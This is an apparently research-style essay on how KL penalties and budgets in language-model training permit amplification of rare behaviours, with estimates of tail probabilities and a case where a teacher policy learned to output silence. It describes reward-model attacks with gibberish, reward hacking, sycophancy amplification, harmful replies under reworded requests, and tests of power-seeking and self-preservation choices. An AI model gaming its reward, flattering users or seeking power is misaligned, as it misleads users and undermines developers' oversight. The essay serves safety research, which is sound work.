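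Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether its estimated shape was stable. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports a much more successful search for high-scoring nonsense. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. In the two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the gibberish responses outscored reference answers written by GPT-5.

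So a high score for nonsense is no longer hard to find. Catastrophic Goodhart also requires scores to keep rising fast enough to offset the growing rarity of the outputs. Zhang and colleagues still describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. When they repeated the gibberish attack with a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. But those rewards came from policies trained to attack the reward model, whereas the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy.

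### Experiments with artificial heavy tails

Since natural examples are uncertain, researchers have built heavy-tailed rewards to see what happens when a model is optimized for them. Kwa and colleagues first simulated best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. They gave each output a random utility and an independent random error, and tried values of n up to 65,536. With normal errors, utility kept rising with n. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, utility rose, then began to decline when n was around 100 or 1,000. Mroueh shows that best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the decline began at no more than about 3.6 to 5.9 nats.

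In a second experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained the language model Pythia 1B with a KL penalty that the software adjusted to bring the divergence towards 0.5. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as true utility and added a heavy-tailed error, based on how often "the" appeared, to make the proxy reward. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later, its replies were mostly that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The researchers caution that the result depends on training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

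Zhang and colleagues used a subtler alteration, raising the proxy scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This makes the tails heavier but leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. The heavier tails probably contributed to the collapse, but raising the scores to a power also made large rewards larger relative to the fixed penalty, which would weaken the penalty's effect.

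Clipping the reward at a maximum value rules out unlimited reward, but it can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward makes it indifferent to the size of very large gains and losses. Clipping also doesn't change how much KL divergence it takes to make an event more likely. If a one-in-a-billion behaviour earns the maximum reward, the reward still encourages it, and its probability can still reach 5.9% within a budget of 1 nat.

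## Does a KL penalty on the reward permit the same amplification?

A KL penalty sets no limit on divergence, so it permits any amplification that a KL budget does. Whether the best policy amplifies a rare behaviour depends on how much extra reward the behaviour earns compared with β, the penalty per nat. Suppose a one-in-a-billion behaviour earns one point more than everything else. Under the best policy, it stays rare if β is 0.1 and becomes near-certain if β is 0.04.

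### The best policy under a penalty

Training with a penalty aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales:

best(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of this formula and work out the KL divergence from any policy q to the best one:

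KL(q ‖ best) = KL(q ‖ reference) − (average reward of q)/β + ln Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average reward of q − β × KL(q ‖ reference) = β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ best).

The left side is the quantity to maximise in training. On the right, Z is the same for every q, and KL(q ‖ best) is zero only when q is the best policy.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect.

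### The switch near β = 1/ln(1/p)

Now let the reward be 1 for outputs in the event and 0 for all others. The formula multiplies the event's odds by exp(1/β). For a one-in-a-billion event, this gives:

| β | Factor on the odds, exp(1/β) | New probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.002% | 0.0002 |
| 0.06 | 17 million | 1.7% | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 33% | 6.1 |
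| 0.04 | 72 billion | 98.6% | 20.4 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | almost 100% | 20.7 |

The event's probability reaches 50% when exp(1/β) is about 1/p, so β is about 1/ln(1/p), or 0.048 here. Making the event certain adds one point of reward and ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence, so at this β the KL penalty equals the added reward.

Lowering β from 0.062 to 0.040, which a developer might consider a minor change, raises the event's probability from 1% to 99%. The threshold falls slowly as the event becomes rarer, from 0.072 for a one-in-a-million event to 0.036 for a one-in-a-trillion event.

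Dymetman makes a related point about ordinary training, where the event is a correct answer. For the best policy to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, or 0.45 if it is right half the time. He therefore suggests choosing the desired success rate and calculating β from it. By the same formula, raising a one-in-a-billion event to 90% requires a β of 0.044. That is only about five times smaller than the β for a 10% event, which is a hundred million times more likely.

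### A bounded reward implies a ratio cap

If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the exponential factors differ by a factor of at most exp(R/β). Z is an average of these factors, so dividing by it makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as before. The best policy therefore obeys a ratio cap of exp(R/β), or a max-divergence limit of R/β nats. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) derives this cap for image generators with a pass-or-fail reward.

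The cap can be much stricter than a KL budget of the same number of nats. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the max-divergence limit is 10 nats, so the probability of a one-in-a-billion event can't rise above 0.002%. A KL budget of 10 nats lets it reach 52%. Clipping the reward is therefore more useful under a fixed penalty than under a budget, because it lowers R.

But the cap is often too large to matter. At β = 0.02 it is about 5 × 10²¹, while a one-in-a-billion event can become at most a billion times as likely.

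The cap also applies only to the exact optimum. By the identity above, a policy that scores 0.01 below the optimum can be 0.01/β nats away from it. At β = 0.1 this is 0.1 nats, enough to produce the one-in-a-billion event in about 1.8% of replies, some 800 times the cap's limit. The optimum still scores higher, but the difference is so small that imperfect training could exceed the cap by a wide margin.

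If the reward is unbounded, the probability ratio has no cap. As Mroueh notes, most reward models are unbounded because their last layer outputs a raw number. With a normally distributed reward, a best policy still exists, but the probability ratio grows without limit as the reward rises. With an exponential tail, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough, and then no best policy exists because the penalised reward can be made arbitrarily large. With the heavy-tailed rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, no best policy exists at any β.

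### Penalties that move

The penalty coefficient β can also vary during training. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that in the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, a controller adjusted β to steer the KL divergence toward a chosen target. The controller raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below, changing it by at most 2% per update.

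Adjusting β towards a target divergence removes the fixed cap on amplification. If β starts at 0.1 and the divergence stays below the target, about 35 updates can halve β, which raises the cap for rewards between 0 and 1 from 22,000 to 485 million. The penalty then effectively acts as a KL budget again. If the one-in-a-billion event were the only source of reward and the target were 10 nats, β would settle at about 0.048 and the event would have a probability of 52%.

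Some newer methods move the reference policy during training. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) penalises divergence from the recent version of the model that generated the training data, with no separate reference model. This helps when many machines generate data with slightly outdated copies of the model. But each round of training applies a new exponential factor to the result of the last one, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it changes in total. If every round reached its optimum, 25 rounds at β = 1 would produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.04 with the original reference.

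### When is a rare behaviour worth its nats?

So far the rare event has been the only source of extra reward. A policy can usually also earn more reward by improving its ordinary outputs, and the two uses of divergence compete.

If ordinary rewards follow a normal distribution, Mroueh's bound lets 10 nats raise the average reward by up to about 4.5 standard deviations. Using all 10 nats to make a one-in-a-billion event 52% likely, with no gain elsewhere, would raise the average further only if the event's reward were more than about 8.7 standard deviations above the original average.

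A policy need not choose between these extremes, however. Since the best policy under a budget is also the best under some β, it has the same exponential form, and it improves ordinary outputs and amplifies the rare event together. The table gives the best policy under a 10-nat budget, assuming that every output in the one-in-a-billion event earns the same reward:

| Reward of the rare event (standard deviations above average) | Its new probability | Gain in average reward (standard deviations) |
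|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 4.47 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 4.48 |
| 7 | 23% | 4.59 |
| 8.7 | 40% | 5.17 |
| 10 | 44% | 5.72 |

The event can therefore become common well before its reward reaches 8.7. At a reward of 7, it makes up almost a quarter of all replies, but the average reward is only 0.12 higher than ordinary improvement alone would give, a difference that a developer watching the reward curve would probably miss. About one output in a billion from a normal distribution scores 6 or more, so a reward of 7 isn't far outside the usual pattern.

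With a pass-or-fail reward, the exponential factor is the same for every output that passes, so a rare trick and an honest solution keep their relative frequencies. Other ways of passing therefore limit how much the trick can be amplified. If the reference policy passes honestly 60% of the time, a one-in-a-billion trick becomes at most 1.7 times as likely. If honest solutions have a probability of only one in ten billion, the same trick is ten times as common as they are and can make up 91% of passing replies. Under the ideal formula, rare tricks gain most on tasks that the reference policy almost never solves honestly.

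### Behaviours with mixed rewards

Most behaviours earn different rewards on different occasions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exponential formula to study sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the best policy changes a behaviour's probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the reference policy's average of exp(reward/β) over replies with the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average over all other replies. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger.

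When β is large, the group with the higher average reward becomes more likely. As β falls, the highest rewards in each group matter more, and the other group can gain instead. For example, suppose that honest corrections always earn 0.5, while sycophantic replies earn 1 one time in a thousand and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalty has about a sixth of the original odds of sycophancy. At β = 0.05, it has 22 times the original odds, even though sycophantic replies earn only 0.001 on average. Checking that a reward model scores good behaviour higher on average therefore doesn't rule out this amplification.

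Shapira and colleagues also observe that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy is confident, which they say effectively eliminates the amplification. This is true for moderate rewards, but for larger ones (m₁ − m₀)/Z can be almost as large as 1/p, which cancels the small factor. That is why the one-in-a-billion event reaches 98.6% at β = 0.04.

### How practical algorithms depart from the formula

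*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that common algorithms only approximate this objective. Some of the ways they differ from it make rare successes much easier to amplify.

GRPO's rescaling divides the rewards in each group of replies by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is tiny when passes are rare, so the division magnifies their reward. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that an idealised GRPO update multiplies the reference odds by

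exp(1/(β√(q(1 − q) + ε))),

where q is the pass rate before the update and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.00001 and a one-in-a-billion pass rate, the division magnifies the reward 316 times. The threshold for β rises from 0.048 to about 15.

This calculation assumes the exact pass rate is known. In practice, the training program estimates it from a small group of replies. If none passes, there is no difference to magnify. If one in a group of 16 passes, the gap between a pass and a fail grows from 1 to 4.1. When Mroueh trained a small model on school mathematics, questions with no correct answers at the start barely improved.

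Changing the goal of training has a similar effect. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of success by exp((k/β)(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹), where s is the new success rate. While success is rare, this has nearly the same effect as dividing β by k. With k = 8 and β = 0.1, a success rate of one in a billion rises to about 18%, compared with 0.002% under the ordinary reward.

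Bhatnagar compared these formulas with results from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before and after a GRPO-style training run with a small KL penalty. The basic formula predicts that the odds of a correct image rise by the same factor on every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation. Applying a single factor to every prompt also predicted an accuracy of 61.5%, below the observed 68.0%, and gains were larger where the original model was weaker. Mroueh's GRPO formula fitted worse, predicting 49.9%. Bhatnagar says the basic formula may not apply because the penalty acts on each step of image generation, the training reward was not strictly pass-or-fail, and training stopped before the optimum. The formulas help explain what a penalty favours, but they don't reliably predict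 the result of a particular run.

Penalising tokens individually causes further differences. Zhang shows that applying the exponential formula token by token gives the same policy as applying it to whole replies only under a special condition on the scaling constants. The software must also estimate the divergence from samples, and its method can change what it penalises. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that one simple estimate of the KL divergence, added directly to the training loss, has an average gradient of zero, so it exerts no systematic pull towards the reference. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also finds that a common incorrect estimate enforces no KL penalty.

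GRPO's usual estimate does pull the policy back, but Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is biased. The gradient weights each sampled token by its reference probability divided by its new probability, so a token that has become a billion times as likely gets a weight of one billionth. For a choice that takes a single token, this is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the new policy. The direction matters greatly for rare events. With a reward of 1 for a one-in-a-billion token and β at 0.1, the intended penalty limits that token's probability to 0.002%, while a penalty in the opposite direction lets it reach about 90%.

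Shah and colleagues found that training with GRPO's estimate was stable, and *On a few pitfalls* reports that penalties in either direction perform similarly while the divergence is small. However, those experiments measured performance on mathematics and other ordinary tasks, and didn't test whether the penalty restrains a behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows.

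## How do the KL budgets in use compare with the rarity of feared behaviours?

Some training runs move a model far enough from its reference policy to make many measured harmful replies certain. One of the few published totals is 6.76 nats per response, enough to guarantee a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 863 replies. Based on measured probabilities for safety-trained chat models, making a harmful reply certain takes between about 1 and 26 nats, depending heavily on how the user words the request. Hardly any probability estimates exist for the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, such as an agent sabotaging its developers' work.

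### Divergence per response

The figure of 6.76 nats comes from Amini and colleagues, who used direct preference optimization to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. This method trains on pairs of better and worse responses, without reinforcement learning. They then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 short prompts to estimate the average divergence from the model before this training. At that divergence, a one-in-a-billion behaviour could reach a probability of 36%. They also trained 36 models by reinforcement learning with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and some of the resulting divergences were below 5 nats and others above.

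The 1.5 nats per reply that Latif and colleagues' training log would allow are enough to raise a one-in-a-billion behaviour to 8.7%.

Other papers report the penalty but not the resulting divergence, for which the range of the reward gives a rough limit. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained two small chat models with penalties they describe as relatively high. For SmolLM-135M, writing up to 20 tokens, the penalty was 0.2 per nat and rewards ran from about −7 to 7, so the best policy could diverge by at most 14/0.2, or 70 nats. For Llama-3.2-1B, writing up to 100 tokens, the penalty was 2 per nat and rewards usually ran from −10 to 10, which gives a limit of 10 nats. The actual divergences were probably well below these limits, but even the 10-nat limit doesn't rule out a total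 as large as Amini and colleagues measured.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments studied how reward scales with KL divergence, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). Lambert says that reinforcement learning algorithms that update the model produce much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which can't exceed 1.8 nats at n = 16.

Developers also watch the divergence to see whether training is working. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a looped language model, which passes text through the same layers several times. The logged KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school mathematics, but reached only 0.003 in a run on harder problems. The paper treats KL that stays this low as a warning that training is unlikely to improve the model. Developers therefore can't keep the divergence near zero, because a useful run requires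 some.

A logged KL value of 0.084 nats is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is the total for a response or an average per token. If it is the total, a one-in-a-billion behaviour could reach a probability of about 0.6%. If it is an average per token and a solution has 200 tokens, the total is 16.8 nats, and the same behaviour could reach 83%.

### Adding up the tokens

By the chain rule, the KL per response is the sum of the KL at each token, averaged over responses sampled from the new policy. A large difference between the policies after some piece of text is therefore weighted by how often the new policy produces that text.

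An average of 0.05 nats per token is only about the divergence needed to change an even choice between two tokens to 66% against 34%. Over 400 tokens, it adds up to 20 nats, enough to give a one-in-a-billion behaviour a probability of 97%. Even at the much lower rate of 0.0019 nats per token in Latif and colleagues' log, a long reasoning response of 8,000 tokens could diverge by 15 nats.

A policy could use almost all 20 nats on its first few tokens, as does the policy that opens every reply with the password. Its average would still be 0.05 nats per token, the same as for a policy that changed its style slightly at every word.

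Some training programs penalise the average log ratio per token. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, divides the summed log ratios by the length of the response, while Lambert's example code keeps the sum. If a program subtracts β times the average from the reward, each nat of total divergence lowers the reward by only β divided by the number of tokens. With β at 0.05 and 400 tokens, 20 nats would lower the reward by 0.0025 points.

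Real training does concentrate its changes in a small share of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team had each trained model solve competition mathematics problems and measured how far its next-token probabilities diverged from the original model's at every position. There was almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. On average, the divergence was largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, although individual responses varied widely.

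When the original model wrote the solutions but took the small fraction of its tokens at these positions from the trained model, its accuracy rose towards the trained model's.

We can't add up the team's figures to get nats of KL because the team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. A token scores about 0.69 whether it goes to certain from one in a thousand or from one in a billion, so the measure shows where the changes are but not how large the rarest ones are.

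### Runs with no penalty

The version with more widespread changes was trained with DAPO, a method with no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) explains that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point. Most token positions still barely changed, but the changes at the rest can add up. In a 5,000-token solution, 17% of positions is 850 tokens, and an average of 0.05 nats at each would total about 42 nats.

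Lambert reports that the penalty is also disappearing from training for agents that use tools. The open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 were trained without one. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. In another run without a penalty, on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, the measured KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes, which Lambert calls a healthy curve.

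Developers of these systems use other methods to keep training stable, mostly by limiting drift from the recent copy of the model that generated the data. Such a run has no budget for total KL divergence, which depends on the reward, the length of training and the learning rate.

A weak penalty may make little practical difference. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a model trained with a reward based on its own token-level entropy collapsed into responses of about 8,100 tokens, close to the maximum length. With a penalty at β = 0.005, the model instead collapsed into responses of about 1,038 tokens, and its final accuracy was slightly lower, at 12.7% rather than 13.9%.

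### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A budget of K nats can make any event certain if its reference probability is at least e^(−K). For an event at that minimum probability, a tester needs about 3e^K samples from the reference policy to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. That is roughly 2,600 replies per prompt for 6.76 nats, 66,000 for 10 nats and 1.5 billion for 20 nats. For all but the smallest budgets, testers need a way to estimate the event's reference probability without waiting for it to happen by chance.

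Importance sampling draws replies from a different model that produces the event more often, then corrects for the difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a chat model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample replies from this altered model and use another model to judge which are harmful. Each harmful reply gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and harmless replies get a weight of zero. The average weight across all replies is an estimate of p.

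The ideal altered model would be the original conditioned on giving a harmful reply. This is the same policy that makes the behaviour certain at a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the original, and every reply from it would have a weight of exactly p. Nobody can sample from it efficiently, so the researchers search for the steering strength and other settings that come closest to it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling would need.

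In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead multiply each completion's probability by an exponential function of a score to favour rare completions. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with the score as the reward. Their program repeatedly cuts a completion at some point, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the change so that the results follow the altered distribution. They then combine samples drawn at several strengths of the exponential factor and remove its effect.

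They used this method to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method estimated probabilities far below the limit of what 4.2 million direct samples could show, which is about 15 nats. Longer runs could still change the estimates in the extreme tail substantially, though the researchers think the order of magnitude is right. Many of the "hard to read" completions were one syllable repeated dozens of times, so the most probable way to produce a rare event may be very different from what a tester has in mind.

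Other work looks for rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the share of random inputs that lead to a given token in small models that always choose the most likely next token. They found that importance sampling, which searches for such inputs, did better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating.

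*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark, whose true probabilities come from running the models on more than four billion inputs. Among tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's evaluation had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, just as nine successive one-in-ten events make a one-in-a-billion event. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token.

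These input probabilities can't be converted into the KL divergence needed to change a policy. A model that always picks the same token for a given input gives every other token zero probability, so changing its choice would take infinite KL divergence. The work is useful mainly because it checks estimates against known answers for probabilities as small as one in a billion, which no one has done for whole replies from a large chat model.

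### Forecasting the worst prompt

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test contains, and some of them will make a rare behaviour much more likely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how likely the behaviour will be on the worst prompt. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour, which is p for a single prompt.

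The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(ln(1/p)). Here ln(1/p) is the KL divergence, in nats, needed to make the behaviour certain on that query. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

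A straight line in these scores means that the KL divergence needed to make the behaviour certain on the worst query falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. If it is 20 nats among 100 queries and 15 among 1,000, the forecast is 11.3 nats among 10,000 and 8.4 among 100,000. The probability of the behaviour on the worst query therefore rises from one in 485 million among 100 queries to about one in 4,600 among 100,000.

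The main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each substance and measured the probability that Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (about 3.9 nats), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

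The behaviour can be worded in more than one way, so the probability of a single sentence understates p. A smaller experiment addressed this by sampling 100 or 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each query and counting those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or 0.4 nats. However, this experiment measured much more common events, since a behaviour with a probability far below one in 500 would rarely appear in the samples.

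The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and all assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals would violate that assumption.

### Harmful replies in nats

Angell and colleagues provide the most direct data for this comparison. They gave five safety-trained chat models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat the safety training). Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. A reply that appears about once in 10,000 samples takes 9.2 nats of KL divergence to make certain.

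They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. The table converts their published examples to nats, using the rewording with the highest estimated probability of a harmful reply.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Nats for certainty | Worst rewording | Nats for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone for their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 26.0 | 0.0015 | 6.5 |
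| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.8 | 0.0014 | 6.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | no estimate | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.9 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

A divergence of 6.76 nats on the prompt could make the harmful reply certain for every reworded request in the table. It could not do so for any original wording with a nonzero estimate, but it could raise even the rarest reply from five in a trillion to about 28%. The 6.76 nats come from a different model and task, so this compares only sizes and doesn't predict that training any of these chat models would produce harmful replies.

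Changing the wording of a request changes the KL divergence needed to make a behaviour near-certain by up to 19.5 nats, almost as much as a one-in-a-billion event requires in total. A developer who measured the behaviour's probability p on the original wording and set a budget just below ln(1/p) would therefore have little protection against a user who phrased the request differently.

The smallest estimates are also the least reliable. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, which can confirm a probability of one in a thousand but not five in a trillion. Importance sampling is correct on average, but if the altered model rarely produces the most likely kind of harmful reply, most estimates will be too low. The zero for Qwen2.5-7B probably means its 1,000 samples contained no harmful reply, not that such a reply is impossible.

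### Behaviours without estimates

Most of these measurements concern harmful text in a single reply. Angell and colleagues left out reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, and their method relies on a judge that a capable model might deceive. Jones and colleagues came closer to the behaviours that safety researchers fear by testing whether any of 100,000 system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options involving power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere. But each question offered only two options, one of them misaligned, so the probability of picking the misaligned option is weak evidence of how often an agent would think of that action and carry it out during ordinary work.

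Training can also lower p before anyone measures it, though not indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when it samples that output. They showed this with two-token completions, where they could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first and then barely at all, while a method that trained a second model to find bad outputs kept reducing it.

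Reducing p a thousandfold, or overestimating it by that factor, adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence needed for certainty, and underestimating it by that factor subtracts the same amount. If the budget is 1 nat and the estimated requirement is 20, such an error doesn't affect whether the budget permits certainty. But 6.9 nats is slightly more than the entire divergence that Amini and colleagues measured, so when the budget and the requirement are within a few nats of each other, a thousandfold uncertainty in p is enough to reverse the answer.

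## Does training find and amplify rare behaviours?

Reinforcement learning can amplify an unlikely behaviour within a KL budget, but training has to find the behaviour first. With a budget of 20 nats, one language model learned to answer a student with silence. But when only complete success is rewarded, training often fails to learn behaviours that appear in fewer than 1% of the reference policy's attempts. It can do much better when partial progress is also rewarded.

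### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. The trained policy wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the policy's reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher.

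The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but found no setting that worked. Once the policy found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. So they built a hard budget into the network. One of its outputs sets the fraction of the remaining nats to use on the next token, and the software blends the new token probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount. It then subtracts the chosen token's log ratio from the remaining budget. The total budget rose from zero over the first half of training to a final value of 10 or 20 nats per episode. The researchers trained three policies with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

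With 20 nats, the policy used much of its budget in the first few replies to establish a pattern of empty replies, and the student's replies became empty too. An empty student reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5. Empty exchanges are also short, so more of them fit into 256 tokens, and the policy switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence.

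Ten nats were too few for the policy to guarantee empty replies or make the change in spacing. It still used almost all of them to make empty replies more likely, with what the paper calls moderate success.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
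|---|---|---|
| Reference and 10-nat policy | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference and 20-nat policy | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

More divergence made the teacher worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, which seems right because a silent teacher is useless but not dangerous. The experiment matters because the policy found an unusual behaviour that its KL budget allowed and its designers had not wanted.

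They also trained the policies further on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budget. This halved the divergence allowed per token, but empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The switch to silence happens near the start, so a longer episode has more conversation after it.

### Why an imitator makes simple behaviours cheap

Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment to test parts of an argument behind a theorem about reference policies that imitate people. In the theorem, trusted people have controlled an agent for some time, and the reference policy predicts what they would do next. It does this with an idealised method called Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might describe the people's behaviour. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and loses weight if it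 predicts badly.

Suppose we add Δ bits of code to any of these programs to make it choose reward-maximising actions once some event E has happened. The altered program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change this ratio. Every program has such an altered version, so together the altered versions hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

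When E first happens, the predictor therefore gives the whole sequence of later reward-maximising actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the altered programs give it. A policy that switches to these actions diverges from the predictor by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

The divergence is small if short code can describe the event and the reward. This is true however safely the people behaved, even if they would never have taken those actions. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the researchers prove that this improvement is extremely slow. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Copying the reference exactly until an unprecedented event occurs adds no divergence, so a policy can also keep its whole budget for what comes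 after.

The theorem alone doesn't explain why 20 nats were enough for silence. Twenty nats are about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary program text, and code that searches for reward-maximising actions would surely be longer. If that code took 200 bits, or 25 characters, the theorem would guarantee only that the switch takes at most 139 nats. The evidence for budgets as small as 10 or 20 nats comes from the experiment.

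The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral gave some probability to silence, a simple behaviour that real teachers would hardly ever show, and training amplified it. But the theorem also relies on reward-maximising policies being simple because a short program can define them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is not simple for that reason, but because it is an easy pattern to continue.

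The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the people's behaviour gives it. If one of those models is correct, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the people are, so it gives zero probability to anything they would never do. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model.

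### What a divergence of ten nats implies

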